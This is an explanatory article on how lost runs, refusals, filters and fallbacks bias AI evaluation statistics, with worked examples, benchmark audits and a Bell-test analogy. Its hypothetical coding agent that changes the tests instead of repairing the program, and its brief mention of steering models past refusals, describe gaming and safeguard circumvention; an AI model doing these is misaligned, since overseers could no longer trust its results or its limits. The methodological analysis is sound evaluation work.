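Consider an evaluation with two settings, 1 and 0, and a behaviour that each run either shows (1) or does not show (0). This gives a table with four cells. Let N₁₀ be the number of attempted runs under setting 1 without the behaviour, let π₁₀ be the share of them that the evaluation records, and label the other cells in the same way. The odds of the behaviour under a setting are the runs with it divided by the runs without it. The odds ratio compares the odds under the two settings:

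true odds ratio = (N₁₁ × N₀₀) / (N₁₀ × N₀₁).

It equals 1 when the behaviour is equally common under both. The evaluator sees N × π runs in each cell, so

recorded odds ratio = (N₁₁π₁₁ × N₀₀π₀₀) / (N₁₀π₁₀ × N₀₁π₀₁) = true odds ratio × (π₁₁ × π₀₀) / (π₁₀ × π₀₁).

The final fraction, which can be called the loss factor, contains all the bias. Jiang and Ding (2016) give a short proof of this long-known result in *The Directions of Selection Bias* and use it to explain an example by the statistician Joseph Berkson. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients, because each disease affects the chance of admission. The true odds ratio is 1, so the odds ratio among hospital patients equals the loss factor.

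The loss factor is 1 if the recorded rate depends only on the setting, since π₁₁ then cancels π₁₀ and π₀₀ cancels π₀₁. It is also 1 if the rate depends only on the behaviour, or if it is a function of the setting times a function of the behaviour. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015) discuss this last case in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*. It can happen when runs are lost to two independent causes. For example, the software might crash more often at high effort whatever the model does, while a provider's filter blocks a fixed share of runs with the behaviour at any effort.

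Other measures are less robust:

| The recorded rate depends on | Rate of the behaviour under each setting | Difference or ratio of the rates | Odds ratio | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setting alone | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct only if zero |
| The behaviour alone | Biased | Correct only if there is no difference | Correct | Correct only if zero |
| Setting and behaviour, as a product | Biased | Correct only if there is no difference | Correct | Correct only if zero |
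| Setting and behaviour, in any other way | Biased in general | Biased in general | Biased | Biased in general |

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 20% of runs under one setting and 40% under the other, with 1,000 attempted runs each. If the evaluation loses 90% of the runs under the second setting at random, the two rates stay the same, but Pearson's r falls from 0.22 to 0.14 because it also depends on how evenly the runs divide between the settings. Now suppose the evaluation loses half of the runs without the behaviour under both settings. The recorded rates become 33% and 57%, and their ratio falls from 2 to 1.7, but the odds ratio stays at 2.67.

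Epidemiologists rely on this property in case-control studies, where they recruit people based on whether they have a disease. The researchers therefore choose the share of sick people in the study. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) gives this as the main reason such studies report odds ratios.

The bias from missing patients can depend heavily on why they are missing. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* reanalyses a trial of screening for patients with osteoarthritis. In the intervention group, 374 of 3,041 eligible patients (12.3%) enrolled and remained for six months, compared with 680 of 4,238 (16.0%) in the control group. High pain was more common among the recorded patients in the intervention group, with an odds ratio of 1.39. If participation depended on the group but not on pain, this odds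 ratio is unbiased.

The reanalysis also considers the case where patients with high pain were equally likely to take part in both groups. If their rate in the intervention group was 16.0%, as in the control group, then about 10.5% of the low-pain patients in the intervention group must have taken part to produce the same total. The corrected odds ratio is then about 0.91, so the apparent harm becomes a slight benefit.

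The odds ratio can become biased when researchers create a yes-or-no behaviour by splitting a continuous score in two. For example, a judge might rate responses as harmless, moderately harmful or severely harmful, and an evaluator might count the last two as "harmful". A filter removes 20% of moderate responses and 80% of severe ones in both of the settings being compared. Before filtering, the first setting produces 50 harmless, 40 moderate and 10 severe responses, and the second produces 50, 10 and 40. Half are harmful in each setting, so the true odds ratio is 1. After filtering, the evaluator records 34 harmful responses under the first setting and 16 under the second, with 50 harmless ones each time, and calculates an odds ratio of 2.1.

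The filter depends only on the score, but severity within the "harmful" category differs between settings, so the recorded rate among those responses differs too. The bias in this example is large because the filter is strict. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* found very little bias when the score only weakly affected the chance of a loss, even when much of the data was missing, and more bias as that effect grew stronger.

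### A false association from lost runs

When a run's chance of going unrecorded depends on both the setting and the behaviour, the recorded runs can show a correlation where none exists. Suppose a coding agent sometimes takes a shortcut, such as changing the tests instead of repairing the program. A researcher runs it 1,000 times at low effort and 1,000 times at high effort, and it takes the shortcut in 200 runs at each level. All the low-effort runs are recorded. At high effort, 5% of the runs with a shortcut and 40% of the others go unrecorded, perhaps because an honest repair takes longer and more often reaches the time limit.

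| Effort | Attempted: shortcut | Attempted: other | Recorded: shortcut | Recorded: other | Recorded share of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| High | 200 | 800 | 190 | 480 | 28.4% |

The recorded data suggest that more effort leads to more shortcuts. The loss factor is (0.95 × 1) / (0.60 × 1) = 1.58, and because the true odds ratio is 1, the recorded odds ratio is also 1.58. Pearson's r is about 0.10. The chi-squared statistic, which measures whether an association in a table could be due to chance, is about 15.7. Chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in 10,000 experiments. The test correctly rules out chance, but it assumes that the table contains a fair sample of runs. Collecting ten times as many runs would leave the false association the same size and raise chi-squared to about 157.

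Partial knowledge of the losses can reveal the direction of the error. Jiang and Ding give conditions for cases where the setting and the behaviour affect the recorded rate in opposite directions. Here, high effort lowers it and taking the shortcut raises it. In such cases, if π₁₁ + π₀₀ is at least π₁₀ + π₀₁, the recorded odds ratio cannot be below the true one. The sums here are 1.95 and 1.60, so the condition holds. An evaluator with good reason to believe that both conditions hold could treat the recorded odds ratio of 1.58 as an upper limit on the true one, even without knowing any of the four rates exactly. That limit would not justify concluding that effort increases shortcuts, since with 330 runs lost, the true share of shortcuts at high effort could be anywhere between 19% and 52%.

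### Why equal recorded rates do not rule out bias

In the shortcut example, recorded rates of 100% and 67% would alert a careful reader. The same problem can arise with no such warning. Suppose that the agent again takes the shortcut in 200 of 1,000 runs under each of two settings, and that the evaluation records exactly 800 runs under both:

| Setting | Shortcut runs recorded | Other runs recorded | Total recorded | Recorded share of shortcuts |
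|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 200 | 700 of 800 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 200 of 200 | 600 of 800 | 800 | 25.0% |

The share of shortcuts appears to double, although the true share is 20% under both settings. The odds ratio is 2.33 and chi-squared is about 41, so the false association is stronger than in the example with unequal rates. This could happen if a safety filter blocked many of the shortcut runs under setting 1 while a time limit stopped long, honest runs under setting 2. Bartlett and colleagues similarly warn that in medical data, the effects of several variables on missingness can cancel out and make a harmful pattern look harmless.

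Unequal recorded rates do not prove bias either. If crashes destroy half of the high-effort runs at random, the recorded share of shortcuts stays at 20%, apart from chance variation. The unequal rates in the audit by Kashif and colleagues are therefore not enough to show that its comparison is biased.

### Classes of missing data

Statisticians sort these cases with a vocabulary that goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. It has three classes:

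- Data are missing completely at random if, as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* puts it, every case has the same probability of being missing.
- Data are missing at random if the probability may vary with information that the researcher has, such as the setting, but does not depend on the missing values once that information is taken into account.
- Data are missing not at random if the probability depends on the missing values even then.

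*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) identifies two meanings of the term in the literature. Rubin's definition requires the condition to hold only for the pattern of missing data that occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The 2013 paper also notes that Rubin's paper did not contain the phrase "missing completely at random". Rubin instead combined "missing at random" with a second condition, that the recorded data are "observed at random".

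Loss that depends only on the setting falls between the first two classes. Seaman and colleagues note that some statisticians call it "covariate-dependent" missing completely at random. It doesn't bias the recorded rate of a behaviour under each setting. Loss that depends on the setting and the item counts as missing at random if the log identifies the item in each lost run and the loss has no other connection with the outcome. In the benchmark with easy and hard questions, for example, the recorded accuracy is wrong, but an evaluator can calculate accuracy separately for each type of question and recover the true 60%. In a Bell test, losses that depend on λ count as missing not at random, because λ determines the outcomes and nobody can observe it.

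The missing-data class alone does not determine whether a recorded statistic is biased. Simple averages can be wrong when data are missing at random, as in the benchmark, and the odds ratio can be right when data are missing not at random. For example, if the evaluation loses, under every setting, half of the runs that lack a certain behaviour, then whether a run is lost depends on the missing value, but the loss factor is still 1.

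AI researchers sometimes classify missing data too hastily. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, along with network delays and exceeded rate limits, as causes of data missing completely at random. That may be right for rate limits, which can interrupt any request, but it is wrong for refusals like those in the audit by Kashif and colleagues, which were much more common for one nationality than for the other.

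*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had language models fill in psychological questionnaires and examined where answers were missing. For a Llama model, the missing answers looked unrelated to particular questions or topics, and the researchers took this as support for data missing completely at random. But the pattern fits equally well with a model that skips a question whenever it would have given an extreme answer. Telling the two apart would require information about the missing answers.

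### Selection after the setting is chosen

Random assignment of settings does not remove the problem. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, trace many biases in medical research to one causal pattern. Researchers restrict their analysis by a variable that is affected by both the treatment, or a cause of it, and the outcome, or a cause of it. Restricting the analysis to one value of this common effect generally creates an association between its causes.

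One example is a study of whether an HIV treatment prevents AIDS, assuming the treatment has no effect. Some treated patients leave because of side effects. Patients with weaker immune systems also leave more often, because their symptoms keep them from attending. A treated patient who stays despite the side effects probably has few other reasons to leave, and so tends to have a stronger immune system. AIDS is therefore rarer among the treated patients who remain than among the untreated patients who remain, and the treatment appears to work. This can happen even if treatment is assigned at random, because patients drop out after the assignment.

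In an evaluation, the common effect is whether a run's outcome is recorded. In the example above, effort and shortcuts both influence this, so they become associated among the recorded runs. The product rule for the odds ratio describes the special case in which both influence whether the outcome is recorded but the odds ratio is still unbiased.

Selection that happens before the assignment does not cause this bias. Hernán and colleagues observe that volunteers cannot cause it in a trial that assigns treatments only after people have agreed to take part, since the treatment could not have influenced their decision. The signal in an event-ready Bell test and exclusions that a benchmark's designers make in advance work the same way. For example, when *JudgeSense* loads the data, it removes factual questions whose only defensible answer is a refusal, before any judge sees either wording of the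 instructions. The results then apply to a narrower range of questions, but the judges face the same questions under both wordings.

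## Refusals, unreadable answers and errors that evaluations leave out

An evaluation run passes through several programs between the request and the score, and it can be lost at any of them. Some losses leave an error in the log, others look like wrong answers, and a few leave no trace.

### From request to score

The table traces one run through Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), when a company such as Anthropic hosts the model.

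| Stage | What can go wrong | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the task | The test environment does not start, or the evaluator leaves the task out | An error, or only a smaller total |
| Sending the request | A rate limit or a network failure stops it | An error in the run's record |
| The provider's filter | A safety classifier declines the request | A normal response marked as a refusal, often with no text |
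| The model's reply | The model declines in its own words, or its output breaks off | The text of the reply |
| Reading the answer | The scoring program finds no answer in the required format | A score of zero with a reason code |
| Grading | A model acting as judge gives no readable verdict | An "unscored" entry with a reason code |
| Averaging | The software merges repeated runs of a task | The separate entries in the log, but not the summary counts |

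Tasks that never start are hard to notice in the results. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, attributes the gap to infrastructure problems. OpenAI never started the other 23 problems, so they are not strictly lost runs, but they could still move the score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

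A program that checks only for errors can miss a block by the provider's filter. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request comes back as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". The response usually names a policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. One area covers prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning, for example in a scratchpad section or a "reasoning" field. Evaluators use such prompts to study how models reach their answers, so a change in the answer format alone could change the recorded rate.

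If the evaluation process crashes, for instance because it runs out of memory, the log can be missing runs that had already finished. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect keeps unsaved results in a separate database for three days after a crash. An evaluator who does not recover them in that time has to repeat those runs or report results without them.

### What goes into the denominator

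UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* works through an evaluation with four runs: a correct answer, an incorrect answer, an error in the scoring code, and a judge's verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because it counts only the correct and the incorrect answer. The summary lists two scored runs and one unscored run, while the error appears only in the record of the run itself. (This assumes that the evaluator has told Inspect to carry on after errors. By default, the first error stops the evaluation.)

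With the score-on-error option, if a run fails while the model is still working, Inspect grades whatever the model had produced by that point. If the third run had failed this way and the grader had marked its unfinished work incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3. Counting both lost runs as failures would make it 1/4. If both would have been correct, the true figure is 3/4.

Evaluations may treat a failure differently depending on whether it came from the model being tested or the judge scoring it. Inspect counts an unreadable answer from the model as incorrect, but leaves out the run if the judge's verdict is unreadable. Similarly, DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a benchmark that sends harmful prompts to an agent, marks a result as inconclusive instead of giving the agent a zero if a content filter blocks the judge. This is fair to the agent, but it doesn't make the remaining runs representative.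 The filter may block the judge most often when the agent's replies are most harmful, and leaving out those runs would make the agent look safer than it is.

Repeating tasks can hide unscored runs, because Inspect normally averages a task's repeats before it calculates the summary. A task with one correct run and one unscored run then counts as fully correct and not as unscored. An evaluation that runs every task twice could lose half its runs and still report no unscored tasks. Averaging also turns both wrong answers and missing answers into zeros, so they can't be told apart in the summary. The log still holds the original labels, so an evaluator who keeps it can count the refusals later.

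Some software can leave failed runs out of the log. LangSmith, LangChain's product for recording and evaluating language-model applications, has a setting that ignores errors, so failed runs never enter the experiment. In LangChain's guide, the evaluator then finds the failed examples and reruns them in the same experiment, which is a reasonable way to deal with rate limits and network faults. If the evaluator skips the rerun, the only sign of the missing runs may be that the experiment has fewer results than the dataset has examples.

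Whether failed requests belong in the denominator also depends on what the evaluation compares. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosting companies, and counted a request as failed if it still returned an error after up to three retries. Companies with frequent rate-limit errors scored lower, which is appropriate when comparing hosting companies. On its public benchmark pages, which evaluate the models themselves, Epoch AI resolves such errors before publishing a score, except in pathological cases.

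In the same tests, one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the requested reasoning effort, so OpenAI's gpt-oss model performed the same at all three effort levels. Counting lost runs would not reveal this fault, because the runs still produced outcomes, but not under the setting the evaluator had recorded.

### Classifying responses before scoring them

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (August 2026) accounts for each of its 11,528 calls. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. Its scores came from five question formats, and it repeated every combination five times. It sorted responses into valid answers, deflections, hedges, refusals, malformed answers and errors. It separately marked responses that reached the length limit, since a response can be cut off and still contain an answer.

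| Model | Valid | Refusals | Malformed | Reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| Hermes | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| The other five | 98.5–100% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.9% | 0–0.8% |

The share of valid answers also depended on the question format. It was 92.3% when the question described intensities in words, but 71.9% when the question asked directly for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another. The trading question also had the highest refusal rate, at 8.6%. A refusal rate measured with one format is therefore a poor guide to the same model's behavior with another.

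The analysis then discarded many more scores than were missing. About 14% of the calls gave no valid answer, but each score draws on several calls, so only 158 of the 3,000 scores (5.3%) were missing. Because the statistical method required a score in every position, the study had to drop every model with a missing score, which removed 37.5% of the scores. Hermes lacked 114 of its 375 scores, Claude lacked 39, and Llama lacked only five.

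The study's main result is that 87.6% of the variation in preferences between models depends on the question format. The study notes that this holds for the five models that remained, all of which nearly always answered. Claude's data had a further problem because every scorable answer it gave to the trading question was exactly zero. These answers were valid but did not rank the outcomes.

*Location Not Found* (2026) gave multilingual models ambiguous questions whose correct answer depends on the country. A judge found no identifiable answer in 18.2% of responses, a single class that covers refusals, off-topic replies and hedges. The share ranged from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew, and from 5% to 51% across models.

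The paper checked whether these losses explained its findings of bias. The ranking of models by their preference for American answers stayed similar when the calculation changed (a rank correlation of 0.81), and a separate measure of regional bias had no clear relation to how often a model gave an answer. Both checks compare models with one another, so they could miss an error that all the models share, for instance if every model tends to hedge when it does not know the local answer.

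Didenko and colleagues excluded unusable responses from their main analysis of moral dilemmas, but as part of a set of 48 variants of the analysis, they also tried replacing each one with the most common answer to the same dilemma. This is a useful check on the decision to exclude, although it tests only one guess about the missing answers. If a model fails mostly when it leans towards the less common answer, excluding those responses overstates the share of the most common answer, and replacing them with that answer overstates it further.

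Requiring a minimum number of usable answers can exclude whole models from a result, as well as individual runs. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether ten models adopt the user's political position. When a short biography described the user as liberal, answers moved in the liberal direction in every model with enough usable responses. The finding therefore excludes models that often failed to answer, and those models may react to a user's politics by declining to answer.

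### Refusals in a bias audit

In the November 2026 audit by Kashif and colleagues, the lost runs were all refusals. The audit used one dataset of questions about how a model would feel towards an American or North Korean person with a mental-health history, and a second about what should be done in practical decisions about such people, including housing assistance, the assignment of tasks at work and caregiving. Three models between them gave 360 responses to each dataset. Of the 720 responses, 154 were refusals, all from Llama 3.1.

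| Dataset | Llama's refusals, North Korean prompts | Llama's refusals, American prompts | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would the model feel? | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| What should be done? | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

The refusal count depended on the style of apostrophe. The search for phrases such as "I can't" used a straight apostrophe, but twenty of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts in the second dataset used a curly one. Before the researchers corrected for this, the search found 38 refusals instead of 58, which gave a ratio of 38/33, or 1.15. The other twenty would have gone on to the scoring stage as ordinary answers. In the first dataset, the search made a smaller error in the opposite direction by catching four real answers that contained a refusal phrase, all of them about North Koreans. Counting these as refusals would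 have raised the ratio from 2.15 to 2.25.

Kashif and colleagues then scored the responses twice, once without the refusals and once with them, using seven instruments: two dictionaries of biased or offensive words, a classifier trained to detect toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. The table shows the ratio of North Korean to American scores in the first dataset for the four instruments that separated, or appeared to separate, the groups.

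| Instrument | Share of refusals flagged | Ratio without refusals | Ratio with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (dictionary) | 1.6% | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| HurtLex (dictionary) | 100% | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 14.3% | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 1.6% | 4.96 | 3.78 |

Putting the refusals back lowered three of the four ratios, which made North Koreans look less disadvantaged even though they had received more refusals. A polite refusal contains no biased words, so a judge that reads it alone usually passes it. Restoring the refusals therefore added 43 mostly clean responses to the North Korean group and only 20 to the American group, which diluted the North Korean group's flagged responses more. If a judge passed every refusal, the number of flagged responses would stay the same while the groups grew from 137 and 160 to 180 each. The ratio would then be multiplied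 by 137/160, which would lower the Llama judge's ratio from 2.38 to 2.04. The actual figure was 2.03, even though this judge flagged nine of the refusals.

HurtLex is an exception only by accident. It contains the word "can", and the software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal matched the dictionary. Without that entry, the ratio with refusals included drops to 0.77. The remaining three instruments were uninformative because the toxicity classifier flagged no refusals and two judges built on Gemma models flagged most responses of any kind.

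A better judge would probably not solve the problem, because the disparity appears only when groups are compared, and a judge that reads one response at a time can't make that comparison. Across the two datasets, the Llama judge flagged 17 refusals, and for ten of them its explanation listed the refusal itself as a harm. It gave the same reason for refusals to American prompts.

Kashif and colleagues recommend a two-channel audit that reports refusal rates for each group separately from bias in the content of the answers given. They would also count separately the answers that open with a disclaimer about being an AI. Among the scored responses in the first dataset, 28 of 160 about Americans and 8 of 137 about North Koreans began this way. Gemma and Mistral, which never refused, gave 10 such disclaimers for Americans and one for North Koreans, so hedging and refusal affected different groups.

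This remedy adds the refusals back to the results, but the content channel still covers only the prompts that received an answer. For Llama in the second dataset, that leaves two responses about North Koreans and 27 about Americans, and two are too few to support any conclusion about how Llama writes about North Koreans.

The study also covers only three models, all with at most 8 billion parameters, and only one of them refused, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is. As evidence that the problem is wider, Kashif and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2024 finding that Llama 2 refused harmless prompts far more often when they involved Muslim-associated names than White-associated ones. Llama 3.1 may have refused North Korean prompts because of sanctions rather than prejudice against the nationality. Only one person did the hand checks, and the researchers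 did not use a random sample to estimate how many refusals their search had missed.

### What a refusal should count as

When a run crashes, its outcome is unobserved, because the model would have finished and the scoring program would have read its answer if the machine had kept working. A refusal is itself the outcome of a completed run.

It is harder to recover a missing answer after a refusal than after a crash. An evaluator can usually get the outcome of a crashed run by restarting it under the same conditions. To learn what a model would have said instead of refusing, the evaluator has to change something, such as the wording of the prompt, the random sampling or the model itself. Kashif and colleagues describe a method by Himelstein and colleagues (2026) that steers a model past its refusals so that it gives an answer. This can reveal biases that a refusal conceals. But users don't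 interact with the steered model, and avoiding the refusal in another way might produce a different answer.

Depending on the evaluation, the same refusal can count as a success, count as a failure or go unscored. DataRobot's benchmark of harmful prompts treats a refusal as safe and scores it 1. A test of ability under Inspect's default rules typically scores it 0. Many bias audits leave it out. Inspect Evals' *XSTest* measures refusal itself, using another model to classify each response as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer. The test includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo, and refusing these counts as an error.

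Bell tests offer only limited guidance on how to code refusals. A physicist can code an undetected particle in any valid way, and the choice affects only how easily the test reveals a violation. In an evaluation, how refusals are coded changes what is measured, so the evaluator has to choose a coding that fits the question being asked.

Filtering out refusals as missing data is most justified when the question is about the content of answers or the underlying model's ability. Kashif and colleagues accept that scoring a two-word refusal produces noise. If a provider's filter stops a request before the model has processed it, a score of zero carries no information about the model's ability. In a test of dangerous abilities, the zero could be seriously misleading, because the model would appear incapable when it had only declined, and someone who found a way round the refusal would have access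 to its full ability. However, filtering out refusals requires a fair-sampling assumption, which is often implausible since models and filters decline requests because of their content.

If the question is how a model treats different users or topics, refusals belong in the results as a separate category. No outcome is then missing because of a refusal, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the model would have said. However, the result is no longer a single number, and someone has to decide how a refusal compares with a poor answer. The evaluator also has to define what counts as a refusal, since partial refusals, hedges, and disclaimers followed by an answer could be classified either way.

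Counting refusals as failures suits a comparison of products, because a user who asks for a working program and gets a refusal does not have one. It also stops a model from gaining by declining difficult questions. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right has an accuracy of 90% on the questions it answered, but it has solved only 45% of the test. However, the score mixes ability with policy. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a zero for a refusal is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect can turn refusals into errors instead, but with its default settings the first refusal then ends the whole evaluation.

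Crashes should not always be treated as missing data either. A network failure has nothing to do with the model, but an agent can also crash its own environment by running a faulty command. UK AISI suggests using score-on-error for evaluations in which such an error is a meaningful result. Inspect also scores runs that reach a time or message limit, and UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* notes that these are nearly always scored as incorrect.

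The cause of a missing answer is therefore a better guide to how to treat it than its form. An empty reply may come from the model, from a filter in front of it or from a fault at the hosting company. An evaluator who records only "no answer" cannot later choose among the three treatments.

### Benchmarks run behind a provider's safeguards

Many testers had to decide how to handle refusals when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, but with added safety classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier declined a request, the tester could accept the refusal or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The second option, which Anthropic calls a fallback, fills in a missing outcome with one from a different model.

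Artificial Analysis (2026) used the fallback and ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 64.9. The fallback to Opus 4.8 occurred on about 8% of tasks overall, 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis describes as a test of real-world work tasks. In September, it tested the successor, Fable 5.1, and reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens (the units of text that a model generates). The June figure for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, not tokens, so the two figures do not show whether the safeguards had become less active.

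Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 for refused tasks, as its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms. The same source lists GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, among the benchmarks most affected. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the Diamond version of GPQA with the fallback, ranking second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A small effect on an average over many benchmarks can hide a very large effect on a single subject.

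Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both kinds of score for Fable 5.1, this time with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It also gives the number of tasks that used a fallback. Readers can use these figures to calculate a third score, which covers only the tasks that Fable 5.1 completed without help.

| Benchmark | Tasks with a fallback | Score with fallback answers | Score if these tasks count as failures | Score on the remaining tasks |
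|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, the treatment of blocked tasks changes the score almost fourfold. The combined service solved 60 tasks (22.9%), of which Fable 5.1 solved 28 without a fallback. Those 28 are 41.8% of the 67 tasks that the safeguards didn't block, but 10.7% of the whole benchmark. All three scores are correct. The 10.7% is closest to what a user without a fallback would get, and the 22.9% describes the combined service. The 41.8% could represent the model's ability on the whole benchmark only if the blocked tasks were no harder than the rest, and the table gives no evidence of that.

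Excluding blocked tasks is safer in a comparison if every model is scored on the same remaining tasks. Fortuin and Fernandez (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, did this for Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks, and on the 917 that both models completed it scored 92.9 to Opus 4.8's 92.0. This comparison is fair for work that Fable 5 accepts. The refused tasks included security reviews and routine biological data analysis, and Opus 4.8 completed all 26. If Fable 5 received zero for them, its average would be 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then lead if it averaged more than about 32 on those tasks, which is likely given its results elsewhere.

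*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports another matched comparison, from a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With the fallback tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. GPT-5.5's two figures are almost equal, which suggests that the safeguards had not simply removed the tasks that were hardest for GPT-5.5. Evaluators can often make this check, because they can use a model without blocked runs to measure how difficult the blocked tasks are.

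Matching fails when too few tasks remain. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks and collected 10,552 run records. In one benchmark, the model answered 7 of 100 tasks. Because the answered tasks were few and differed in difficulty, LatchBio found a numerical comparison with Opus 5 very difficult, so it described individual improvements instead. Refusals varied by subject, with Fable 5.1 almost always refusing tasks on pathogens and never refusing tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

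Refusal rates also depended on the harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5 had shown the opposite pattern on most benchmarks. An evaluator who compared the two harnesses using only answered tasks would be comparing different sets of tasks, and how the sets differed would depend on the model. Many refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. LatchBio suspects that the contents of the data files triggered these refusals. If so, a model could refuse in one run of a task and complete another run of the same task, depending on which file it opened.

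Results also depend on when a model is tested. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time, then released it again with a new cybersecurity classifier. After the re-release, Fable 5 scored 54.8% on the software-engineering benchmark run by the company Mercor, roughly 10 points below its June result. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to harmless coding requests that the classifier sent to Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3% on the same test. Scores for office work barely changed. Two results reported for "Fable 5" can therefore come from different mixtures of the two models.

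To recover the mixture of models, an evaluator has to check which model produced each reply, because a search for refusals can miss replies from the fallback model. According to Anthropic's guide, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so no refusal is recorded for them. If the fallback model is overloaded, the evaluator receives the original refusal instead, so the share of lost runs can depend on how busy the provider's computers were.

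When a request concerned the development of advanced AI models, one safeguard in Fable 5 could initially weaken the answer without refusing or notifying the user. Fortuin and Fernandez point out that their count of refusals could not include these cases, which would show up only as slightly worse answers. Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible one on 11 June, the day after their test, and called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. While the invisible version was active, an evaluator with a complete log of attempted runs would have counted the affected runs as recorded, found a recorded rate of 100%, and had no reason to suspect that some of the outcomes came from a deliberately weakened system.

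## Time limits, retries and paired runs

Detecting every particle does not guarantee a fair sample, because the experimenter must still decide which detections belong together. When the source emits pairs at random moments, experimenters usually count two detections as a pair if they fall within a short time window. If a station's setting affects how long its particle takes to register, the setting also affects which pairs enter the statistics. AI evaluations that compare runs in pairs can have a similar problem.

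### The coincidence loophole

Larsson and Gill described this problem in 2004 in *Bell's inequality and the coincidence-time loophole*. They were examining a claim that Bell's inequality had ignored time. The proposed counterexamples turned out not to be local models, but Larsson and Gill noticed that timing could matter even in a local one. According to *Bell violation with entangled photons, free of the coincidence-time loophole*, physicists had until then thought it trivially true that matching detections by time did no harm. Nearly every photon experiment had therefore relied on an unstated "fair-coincidence" assumption, that the matched pairs are a fair sample of all the detected pairs.

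In Larsson and Gill's model, both stations detect every particle. Each detection happens on time, one unit early or one unit late, depending only on that station's setting and the shared information. The experimenter accepts time differences of up to 1.5 units, so a pair is dropped only when one detection is early and the other is late. The table illustrates this with a simplified version that has four equally common kinds of pair. Detections are on time unless marked.

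| Kind of pair | Left at a | Left at a′ | Right at b | Right at b′ | Settings at which the experimenter drops the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1, late | +1 | +1, early | a′, b′ |
| 2 | +1 | −1, late | +1, early | +1 | a′, b |
| 3 | +1, late | +1 | +1 | −1, early | a, b′ |
| 4 | +1, late | −1 | −1, early | +1 | a, b |

In the top row, ab, ab′ and a′b are all +1, which raises S, but a′b′ is also +1, which lowers it. The experimenter never sees this unfavourable product, because at a′ and b′ the left detection is late and the right one is early. The experimenter misses the one unfavourable product in each of the other rows in the same way. The recorded correlations are therefore 1, 1, 1 and −1. They give S = 4, compared with 2 over all pairs, even though the experimenter keeps 75% of the pairs at every pair of settings.

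Neither station needs information about the other's setting. In the top row, the left detection at a′ is late whatever happens on the right. The experimenter keeps it if the right station uses b, where the right detection is on time, and drops it if the right station uses b′.

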